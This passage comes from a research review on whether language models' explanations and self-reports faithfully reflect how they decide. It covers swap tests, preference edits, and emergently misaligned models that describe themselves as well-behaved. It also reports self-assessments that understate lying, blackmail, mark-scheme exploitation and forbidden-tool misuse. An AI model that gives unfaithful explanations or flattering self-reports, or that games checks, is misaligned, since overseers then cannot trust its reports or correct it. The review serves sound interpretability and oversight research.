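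In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned over 50,000 dollars in 1994. It named her occupation as the main reason and did not mention her race or marital status. For a divorced Black woman with the same job and education, the model answered that she earned less. Because race and marital status both changed, the pair does not show which of them mattered, but the explanation gave a reader no reason to expect that either would.

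The wider results don't support the example's suggestion that models conceal their prejudices. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were almost equally common whether race, sex or age changed between the two cases or stayed the same. They were more common when education changed, and in the breast cancer data they were 83% more common when radiation therapy changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. If that is right, an edited model could correctly report that it favors quiet and still misstate how much floor space it would give up for it.

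### The swap test

A simulator might do better with any sensible explanation, whatever its source. A paragraph on blood sugar points the simulator to what matters in diabetes, and any argument for the original answer makes the simulator less likely to predict a change. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used only the top models in each family so that the substitutes would be well written.

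| Model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's | Advantage of its own (points) | Share of NSG kept after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanations improved predictions more than another model's did, by margins too large to be chance. But the other model's explanations still gave roughly nine tenths of the gain (last column, calculated from the other figures).

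One pair of cases illustrates the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, badly paid saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, whereas Sonnet stressed that her pay was low and her position junior for someone of her age and degree. In the second case, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave, as one would expect from their explanations. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

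The shared nine tenths of the gain are harder to interpret. They may reflect general help that any informed paragraph would provide. But the models learned from similar text and may judge diabetes by similar rules. If so, an accurate description of one model's rule would also fit the others, and faithful explanations would produce a large shared gain. The swap test can't distinguish these possibilities, and because it uses only cases where both models gave the same answer, it favours cases where they also had the same reasons. A preference edit could distinguish them. If the edit gives a model an unusual set of attribute weights, no unedited model will share its rule. Another model's explanation should then lose most of its value for predicting the edited model's choices, while an accurate self-explanation should remain useful.

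Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-explanations to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's decisions that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs. A model can also consult its own hidden reasoning when it writes an explanation, but this can't account for all of the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models do no such reasoning and still had a small one. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's own explanations had an advantage of 8.9 points over explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the estimate is rough, with an interval from 4.5 to 13.2.

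Other explanations for the advantage don't involve a model inspecting itself. Mayne and colleagues say in their summary that models may simply have learned facts about themselves in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which a self-report has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. The swap test falls well short of that standard, because the substitute explainer described its own answer and saw none of the other model's choices. An outsider who had studied a dozen of those choices might have closed a gap of two or three points.

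The view is only that a model's explanations carry information about how it decides, so it could be true even if the model has no privileged self-knowledge. But the explanations would then be less useful to a developer, who could get most of the same information by asking a different model to explain the first model's answer.

### Moral dilemmas

In six of the seven datasets, the model judges a fact, such as whether a patient is ill. In the seventh, Moral Machines, it judges which of two outcomes is better, so this dataset is the closest to a test of preferences. It also gave the weakest result, with an NSG of 6.0% compared with 42.8% on diabetes, and the advantage of self-explanations shrank to 0.9 points. Explanations made the simulators' predictions worse for the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma 3 models, including Gemma 3 12B, which had an NSG of −30.4%.

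The dilemma in which GPT-5.2 let the men die both times comes from this dataset. In the first version, the car's passengers were two male doctors, a male executive and another man. The car could hit a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations, who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. In the explanations that Mayne and colleagues print, both models objected to actively steering into people, and GPT-5.2 added that pedestrians deserve special protection even when they cross illegally. When the men and women swapped places, both models chose to swerve into the pedestrians, contrary to their explanations. Neither had given gender as a reason, and their explanations misled all the simulators.

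But each model answered each version only once. A model that is indifferent between two groups of four may choose at random, so a single reversal could be luck. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. If so, its explanation was accurate, but it earned no credit in the scoring because nobody can predict an arbitrary choice. Such indifference would pull NSG towards zero but would not produce −30.4%, which requires explanations that mislead simulators more often than they help them.

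*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests where such explanations might come from. It rated models' moral arguments by stage of moral development and found the ratings nearly constant across six dilemmas, with averages between 5.28 for a stolen-food dilemma and 5.61 for a trolley problem. People tend to reason at different stages in different situations. If a model defends every choice with the same high-minded principles, its reasons will be of little use for predicting where its choices will differ. The evidence is indirect, since two arguments at the same stage can still favour different people.

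The pairs may also have been harder. In the other datasets, at most two listed features changed between cases. The dilemmas in a pair had the same types of character but different numbers of each, such as two men and one woman in one dilemma and one man and two women in the other. Mayne and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between datasets for reasons like this. Still, scores were similarly low in a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, where Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. Both models had scored about 35% in the main experiment.

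Choosing a flat involves a list of plain features, like a medical case, and has no correct answer, like a moral dilemma. If models explain dilemmas badly because they fall back on moral principles, they may explain choices between flats quite well. But their explanations may help less if medical explanations helped mainly because everyone involved, including the simulators, had learned the same medicine, since there is no comparable shared knowledge about how much floor space a quiet street is worth.

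### Stated criteria and measured influences

When Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers, the two-point gain from explanations amounted to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' reasons for their guesses are more informative. Participants did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, but had to guess when the question changed a condition the explanation had not discussed. For example, one explanation had said that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align", and a participant could not tell whether they still did. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and led people to abandon correct guesses.

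The view that explanations reveal how a model decides is therefore strongest for explanations that state a rule covering the new case. Hong and Roth do not claim that even these explanations reveal how the model decides, because an explanation can improve predictions and still be a justification made up afterwards.

If self-explanations reveal how a model decides, they should compare well with direct measurements of what influenced it. In their later comparison, Hong and Roth measured influence by feature attribution, altering parts of the input and recording how much the probability of the model's answer changed. They turned the results into plain statements that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence or word. GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of three small open models on 1,204 pairs of reading comprehension questions about shared passages.

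| What the simulator read | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The results seem to show that a model's own reasoning reveals more than the measurements do, and that reasons given after the answer reveal little. This reading is uncertain because the prompts printed in the study give the simulator both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. A quoted sentence may therefore help because it contains facts needed for the next question, whether or not it influenced the model, which would explain why rewording the evidence removed most of its benefit. Influence did matter somewhat,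 since the most influential sentence raised accuracy for one of the models, Llama-3-8B, by 16.9 points, while a randomly chosen sentence raised it by only 4.5. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, however, the most influential sentence added only 3.9 points, while Llama's reasoning still added 17.9.

The step-by-step reasoning also helped in a test where it could not pass on facts from the passage. Hong and Roth trained a small student model to imitate another model's answers, with or without its explanations, and then gave the student new questions with their passages. Training on the reasoning improved the student's imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral-7B by 3.3, while training on the influential sentences did not help. The reasoning may have taught the student how Llama reads a passage, or it may have made the student a better reader in general, which would bring its answers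 closer to those of any competent model.

Their results with borrowed reasoning favour general ability as the source of the gain. For each of the three models, reasoning from the other two produced between 87% and 94% of the gain that the model's own reasoning did, almost the same range as in the swap test.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user helped simulators more than the full reasoning, which was about five times as long. Their simulators could see every feature of both cases, so quoting the input gave no advantage. Simulators in a test with flats would also see every feature, so this result is the better guide. It suggests that the tester should ask the model for its reasons instead of relying on its reasoning transcript.

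### What unedited models leave open

None of these models had undergone a preference edit. The results show that explanations carry some information about decision rules learned in ordinary training, but not whether a model's explanations would change to match if someone changed the rule.

The nearest evidence concerns Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Mayne and colleagues found that NSG was flat or falling during the initial training on text, then rose during the later stages, which teach the model to act as an assistant and include the preference training that *The Value Axis* used for its edits. NSG reached 34.3% in the largest version. But the researchers tested each version's explanations only against that version's own choices, not a later version's, so the rise may mean that Olmo became better at explaining itself in general.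 In one branch, an extra round of fine-tuning on example conversations lowered NSG, so a preference edit, which is also an extra round of fine-tuning, might lower it too.

Explanations of unusual behaviour may also be less useful for prediction. *Would this change your answer?* found that explanations from specially trained models misled strong simulators, and it had selected behaviours because they were unexpected. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Nobody would infer that cause from general knowledge of programming, whereas general knowledge of medicine helps a lot in predicting decisions about a heart patient. A preference edit with random weights falls between these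 cases, because the simulator can see every feature that matters but can't work out how much each one counts from what it knows about people or flats.

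## The case that edited models can report their new preferences

If a developer gives a model random attribute weights, the model can't work them out from common sense or knowledge of other models. If it can still state them, it must have information that came from the edit. Plunkett and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the closest existing study to a full test of an edited model's explanations. Both models reported their new preferences with moderate accuracy, although nobody had trained them to do so.

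### A hundred characters with random preferences

The researchers paired each of 100 characters with one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condominiums, Thor between refrigerators and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for Bourne were suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. For each character, the researchers drew a weight for each attribute uniformly at random from −100 to 100. A negative weight means the character wants less of that attribute, so Bourne was as likely to want a noisy machine as a quiet one.

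These target weights determined every choice. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the values of options *a* and *b* on attribute *i*, and *wᵢ* the character's weight for it. The character chooses *a* if the following sum is positive and *b* if it is negative:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \, \frac{a_i - b_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Dividing by the attribute's range puts decibels and gallons on the same scale.

The training data consisted of 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. Each example described two options and gave the one the character would choose. The examples never included the weights, so a model had to infer from Macbeth's 50 choices whether he cared about ceiling height.

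The researchers then used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained each model's 50 new choices per character. These learned weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so the edit largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model ten times per character how heavily it weighed each attribute, and averaged its answers. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

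### Ruling out common sense

Most people like high ceilings, but half of the characters who care about ceilings want low ones. A model that reported what most people like would therefore be wrong half the time.

Common sense could still help if the edit was incomplete. Suppose Macbeth's target was a strong dislike of high ceilings, but the model learned only a mild dislike because some of its old liking remained. A report based on common sense would then match the part of the learned weights that the edit had failed to replace. But the base models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), which suggests that the edit left little of the old preferences in place.

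However, a model can learn to choose well before it can report its preferences accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the task with the open model Qwen3-32B in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. The correlation between the model's reports and its choices was only 0.25 when it had already learned to choose well, and rose to 0.83 after further training.

### Training on accurate reports

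In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the edited models on examples of correct reports. Each example paired the request for weights with one character's target weights as the answer. They trained the models on 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

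The examples contained nothing about the tested characters, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned from the preference edit. But some of the improvement may have come from learning how to use the scale, for instance that large negative weights are as common as large positive ones. The method also requires knowing the true weights in advance, unlike methods that reward a model when its explanations and choices agree.

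The third experiment tested preferences that the edit had not changed. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new characters, relying on their existing ideas about matters such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would like. Before training on reports, their reported weights correlated with the weights behind these choices at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. After training, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite from studies of people is about 0.80.

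Before the report training, both models described their unedited preferences slightly less accurately than the random edited ones, even though common sense should make unedited preferences easier to report. Edited preferences therefore don't seem especially hard for a model to describe. This is somewhat reassuring after Terry's sports-team models, whose explanations often made no sense. But the same edited models gave both sets of reports, so the comparison can't rule out a general loss of the ability to explain, which would have lowered both correlations.

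### From correlations to predicted choices

A correlation doesn't directly measure how many choices a simulator could predict. Suppose the simulator adds up the differences between two options, using the reported weights, and picks the option the total favors. How often will its pick match the choice of a model that uses the learned weights?

The flats example gives the answer for two attributes. The weights were 1 for quiet and 2 for size before the edit, and 3 and 1 after it, so the models disagreed when one flat's lead on quiet was between a third of the other's lead on size and twice that lead. Draw each pair of flats as an arrow on a plane, with the second flat's lead on size as the horizontal coordinate and the first flat's lead on quiet as the vertical one. The pairs on which the models disagree form a wedge between lines with slopes of 1/3 and 2, which are at angles of about 18° and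 63°, so the wedge is 45° wide. Listing the same flats in the opposite order reverses the arrow, which gives a second 45° wedge opposite the first. If arrows are equally likely to point in every direction, the models disagree on 90° out of 360°, or a quarter of pairs.

The angle between the two sets of weights, drawn as arrows on the same plane, is also 45°, and the two angles always match. Let **w** be the learned weights, **v** the reported weights and **d** the differences between two options. A chooser with weights **w** picks the first option when **w**·**d**, the sum of the weighted differences, is positive. It is indifferent when **d** lies on the line at right angles to **w**, and a chooser with weights **v** is indifferent when **d** lies on the line at right angles to **v**. These two lines meet at the same angle *θ* as the weights, and the choosers disagree only when **d** falls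 within that angle.

With five attributes, **w** and **v** still lie in a single plane, and only the part of **d** that lies in that plane affects either choice. If **d** is equally likely to point in every direction, so is that part of it. Two wedges of angle *θ* out of a full turn of 2π make the share of disagreements *θ*/π. The cosine of *θ* measures how similar the two sets of weights are:

$$\rho = \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{w}|\,|\mathbf{v}|} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

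The same result is standard for perceptrons, simple networks that classify an input by the sign of a weighted sum. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to calculate how often a "student" perceptron will classify an input differently from the "teacher" it learned from.

Treating GPT-4o's correlations as cosines gives these estimates:

| Weights that the simulator uses | Correlation with the learned weights | Choices predicted correctly |
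|---|---|---|
| The base model's report | 0.10 | 53.2% |
| The edited model's report | 0.54 | 68.2% |
| The edited model's report after training on reports | 0.74 | 76.5% |
| The target weights of the edit | 0.84 | 81.7% |

A simulator without information about the weights would be right half the time. The edited model's report therefore gives a gain of about 18 points out of a possible 50, which is an NSG of 0.36. After training on reports, NSG is 0.53. The 0.36 is close to the best result that Mayne and colleagues found for unedited models, but their simulators were also given one of the model's answers. A simulator given a few of GPT-4o's choices would have a baseline accuracy above 50%.

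The last row of the table suggests a reasonable standard for the others. Even a developer who knew exactly what the edit was meant to instil would mispredict nearly one choice in five. Some of these mispredictions reflect real differences between the target preferences and those the edit produced, and some come from measurement error, since five weights can be estimated only roughly from 50 choices. Measurement error tends to lower all the correlations, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher in every row.

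The correlations are also only approximate substitutes for cosines. Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters, but the formula needs a separate cosine for each character. Suppose a model's reports were perfect for half of the characters and unrelated to the true weights for the rest. The pooled correlation would be about 0.5, from which the formula predicts 67% agreement. But the simulator would get every choice right for the first half and 50% right for the rest, or 75% overall. Pooling also gives more influence to characters with large weights. And unlike a cosine, a correlation doesn't change when all the reports are too high or too low by the same amount.

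Differences between options may not be equally likely in every direction either. If the tester draws each attribute's value independently, the formula is still nearly right. But large flats usually cost more, so on real flats a simulator with the wrong weights for size and price might do better or worse than the formula predicts, depending on whether its errors cancel out.

### Numbers and sentences

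The percentages in the table are calculations. No person or second model tried to predict GPT-4o's choices from its reports, and one that did might do worse. Few people would multiply five weights by five differences for every pair. A language model told that Macbeth wants low ceilings might still predict that he would choose high ones, because the common sense that helps it with a heart patient would mislead it here.

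The reports were also lists of numbers, not reasons in ordinary language. The prompt named all five attributes and required a weight for each. A model that explains itself freely has to choose what to mention, and it could leave out an attribute whose weight it would have reported correctly if asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can report what influences them, not whether models do so spontaneously.

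A sentence of explanation might still be more useful than the numbers. By the same geometry, if the weights are random, a reason that correctly names only the most important attribute, and whether the model wants more or less of it, is enough to predict about 74% of choices. Giving the right direction for all five attributes, without their importance, is enough for around 84%. Both figures are higher than the 68% for GPT-4o's five numbers. A report with every direction right but no information about size would correlate with the weights at about 0.87, so GPT-4o must often have reported liking an attribute when its choices showed a dislike. Its reports were limited mainly by errors, so an ordinary explanation need not lose much information by being less precise. Nobody has checked whether the edited models would name the right attribute in a sentence.

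Another limitation is that the preferences belonged to characters. The model chose as Macbeth or Thor, and it may have learned their tastes the way it learns other facts about people. *Can LLMs Introspect?* credits the study with strong controls against guessing from the input, but notes that the reports may reflect stored knowledge instead of any monitoring of the decision. This hardly matters for prediction, because accurate stored knowledge is just as useful to a simulator. It matters more for a developer who edits the model's own preferences, because a model that describes Macbeth well could still describe itself badly.

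### Models that name their own tendencies

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious decisions, and the models could then report whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse. The training data never stated the tendency, and the conversation contained no examples of it. Models they trained to write insecure code could also describe what they had learned to do.

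These reports are closer to ordinary explanations than a list of weights is, but they contain much less information. "I take risks" would help a simulator predict whether the model prefers a gamble to a safe payment of the same average value. When the safe payment is larger, the simulator also needs to know how much average value the model would give up to gamble, which the report doesn't include. A model that guesses between two possible tendencies also has an even chance of being right. Plunkett and colleagues designed their random weights partly to find out whether models could report anything more detailed.

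### Self-reports of misaligned models

Two later studies test models' self-reports after training that had wide side effects. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it harmful on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples in these studies were bad answers instead of choices between options, so neither study edited preferences in the strict sense. They are still relevant because a developer would particularly want an edited model to report changes that nobody intended.

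In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained them on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code. At each stage, they measured the models' harmfulness on 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to describe themselves, for example as good or evil. Both measures ran from 0 to 1.

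The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with how harmfully they behaved. Average harmfulness was 0.07 for the base models, 0.71 after the wrong trivia answers and 0.43 after the corrections. The self-ratings started near zero, rose to 0.62 and fell to 0.14. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between behaviour and self-rating was 0.79.

However, the models recovered less than their descriptions suggested. The corrections reversed most of the rise in self-rated harmfulness but less than half of the rise in harmful behaviour. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models, since the largest model's score on the behavioural test fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because it used only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. A model that was usually harmless could therefore score badly and still be right to describe itself as mostly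 harmless.

The models' self-ratings also depended on the question format. Models trained on wrong trivia answers rated themselves as very harmful when they had to pick one of two labels, but as less harmful when they had to give a number. Vaugrante and colleagues first asked open questions about the models' intentions, but switched to fixed options because the answers were often too ambiguous or random to classify. A study of free-text reasons would face the same problem, although a simulator's predictions offer a way to score such answers.

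Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that self-reports can also fail to match behaviour. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different kinds of bad data, then showed each copy descriptions of a well-behaved and a harmful AI system and asked which it resembled.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Description that the model chose |
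|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice | 87–93% | The harmful system, in 96–100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | The well-behaved system, every time |
| Security advice | 97% | The well-behaved system, every time |
| Legal advice | 92% | The well-behaved system, every time |

A simulator that believed the models trained on security and legal advice would expect harmless answers and often be wrong.

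The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Weckauff and colleagues also used the earlier study's graded self-assessment, and the three models that chose the well-behaved description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the base model. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had rated themselves 0.36 on average for harmfulness, which Vaugrante and colleagues counted as evidence of self-awareness. A similar shift can therefore count as success if the test is whether the rating moved, but as failure if the model has to choose which description fits it. Prediction is closer to the second test, because a simulator has to commit to an answer and a slightly raised rating may not change its guess.

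Weckauff and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise their own answers, which is close to asking them to predict their own behaviour. They showed each model a question, its real answer and an invented answer of the opposite kind, and asked which it was more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Each model seemed to choose according to a fixed description of its behaviour, and was right when its real answer fit that description.

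After a preference edit, a self-description of this kind would predict the model's typical choice but miss the exceptions. The edit might also leave the self-description unchanged. In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, Weckauff and colleagues found that the patterns associated with harmful behaviour and with self-assessment were nearly independent, so training could change one and leave the other mostly unchanged. They don't know which property of the training data determines whether the self-description changes too, so a developer can't yet tell from the examples used in an edit whether the model's self-description will change along with its choices.

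## The case that models describe AI assistants in general, not themselves

A model can predict its own behaviour using only general information about AI assistants. Suppose most assistants change their answer when a user disputes it on moral philosophy but keep it on arithmetic. A model trained on text about AI assistants can describe this pattern in the first person and be right. On this view, a model's self-description helps a simulator because assistants behave alike, so a description of any other assistant would help about as much.

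Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, suggest that models may describe AI assistants in general because the text they learn from describes how AI assistants behave, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own behavior. If so, an edited model would be worst at describing what the edit changed.

### Asking about "you" and asking about AI agents

Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model entries on nine evaluations. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with reasoning on and once with it off. Seven evaluations measured factual knowledge, demographic bias, giving way to a user who disputes a correct answer, exploiting a faulty exam mark scheme, misusing forbidden tools, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar harms. In the other two, the model played an airline's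 service agent, and the researchers counted how often it broke company policy and how often it passed the customer to a human.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the academic subject of the disputed answer. The researchers measured how often each model showed the tested behavior under each condition. They then scored 15 methods of predicting these rates by how well the predictions correlated with the measurements. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. The score therefore reflects whether a method identifies the conditions in which a model is more likely to give way, regardless of its overall rate.

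| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, given its record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
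| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The plain question in the first row was almost useless. Llama-3.3-70B answered zero for every subject when asked in how many of 100 such situations it would give way.

Self-knowledge should be much more likely to show up with the exact items, because the model reads the question and the user's objection and only has to predict its own next move. The correlation rose to 0.24, but the models did just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". The general question scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance and depends on a single evaluation, which tested the misuse of forbidden tools. Models mostly denied that they would misuse the tools, and their self-predictions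 scored 0.06, against 0.43 for the general question. Over the other eight evaluations, the two questions average almost exactly the same.

The 0.35 for other models overstates their advantage because it uses the average of about ten models' answers, and averaging cancels some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

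A model asked about agents in general may just imagine what it would do itself. There is some evidence for this. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how a named rival would do on factual questions, the answers fit the answering model's own accuracy (0.28) better than the rival's (0.21). So asking about agents in general doesn't completely stop a model from drawing on itself. But if models learned much about themselves this way, their answers would fit their own behaviour clearly best, and the gap between 0.27 and 0.25 is tiny.

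### How much there was to know

A low score for self-prediction means little if the model's behaviour had nothing distinctive to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated what share of the reliable variation in a model's rates is specific to that model. Let *r* be the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and let *c* be the noise ceiling, here the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach. Then

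$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

The squared ratio of the correlation to the ceiling is the proportion of the reliable variation in a model's rates that the other models' average accounts for. If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the average accounts for 44%, and the remaining 56% is specific to the model.

The share was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models do poorly on the same subjects, and about 0.10 for exploiting the mark scheme. In these two areas, even a model with perfect self-knowledge could barely improve on a general description, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. The share was 0.76 for demographic bias and 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy, where a model with self-knowledge should have done much better than a general description.

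On both airline evaluations, the question about "you" scored about 0.20 higher than the general one. But each score is based on only seven conditions, the models saw only the opening of a long conversation, and other models' answers about themselves did roughly as well. Demographic bias is a better test because the model sees everything that matters and there are 33 conditions, and both questions scored 0.26 on it. Only seven of the 12 entries had rates reliable enough to include, but this is still the strongest single result for the view that models describe AI assistants in general.

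The shares are upper limits on what a model could report, since some of its peculiarities may be stable but impossible for it to describe. They also depend on which other models are in the comparison.

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, self-predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour after allowing for other models' behaviour, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Some of this may come from reading the items well, which would help predict any model. In the swap test by Mayne and colleagues, models' own explanations had a small advantage, which also counts against the strictest version of the view, that self-descriptions contain nothing specific to the model. Both results fit a weaker version, in which most of a self-description is general and a little is about the model.

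### Outside readers with the same evidence

The outside model in the table was Claude Sonnet 4. Given each model's record (its measured rates under other conditions), it predicted the remaining rates better than the model itself did from the same record. Claude might just be better at interpreting records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's. The records were informative, but on average the models predicted behaviour no better when the record was their own (0.24) than when it was another model's (0.25).

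*Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict its own answers and a second to predict the first model's answers, using the same kind of data for both. The first model did better, which suggested that it had information the second lacked. *Would this change your answer?* repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training them to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

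In two further studies, methods that didn't require self-knowledge did as well as models' own reports. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge whether they had written a text at a high or low sampling temperature. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that a simple linear classifier that read only the input matched the models' own reports in the tests it examined.

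The positive result in *Looking Inward* may also matter less for explanations than it seems. Blandfort and Pawar similarly trained four models to predict properties of their next answer, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its predictions of how often it would do something across many situations hardly improved (0.18 to 0.19). A model can predict a single answer by partly working it out, but that doesn't help a simulator who has only the model's stated reasons and a new pair of flats. The simulator needs a description of how the model chooses in general.

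### A flattering bias

Models answered differently when asked about themselves rather than AI agents in general, mostly in their own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher when working from a description.

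The wording of the questions may cause some of this difference. "Would you lie?" can be answered with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about agents in general calls for an estimate. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question was changed.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question because it removes most of the understatement, but it did not make the predicted rates more accurate. From a description alone, predictions about agents in general missed the measured rate by 27 points on average, and self-predictions missed it by 25. For exploiting the mark scheme, predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high, while self-predictions were 2 points too low. After a preference edit, understatement should matter most when the new preference would reflect badly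 on the model, and much less when it is harmless, such as a preference for quiet flats.

### Do assistants share preferences?

These evaluations mostly measured misbehaviour and accuracy. For the view to hold for preferences, models must also have similar preferences, and they largely do.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, the typical rank correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79 across ten kinds of question. All 20 preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments. On professional tasks from nine sectors, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models had almost no preferences in common. Models diverged further when they were given free time and tools.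 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A general description of AI assistants should therefore predict a model's choice of questions quite well, but its choice of work or pastimes less well.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even closer agreement. Ten models chose between courses of action in dilemmas from Reddit, with each action expressing one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. The rates at which any two models favoured each value correlated at 0.99 or more, but a model's rates correlated at only about 0.32 with its own answers to a standard values questionnaire. Another model's choices therefore predicted a model's priorities far better than that model's own questionnaire answers did.

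However, ten totals can match almost perfectly even when individual choices differ. The average of 47 human participants also correlated with the models at 0.99, so the agreement may largely reflect which advice is sensible in those dilemmas. Individual participants differed from one another much more than the models did, but each answered only about 107 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000, so some of the extra variation is due to chance.

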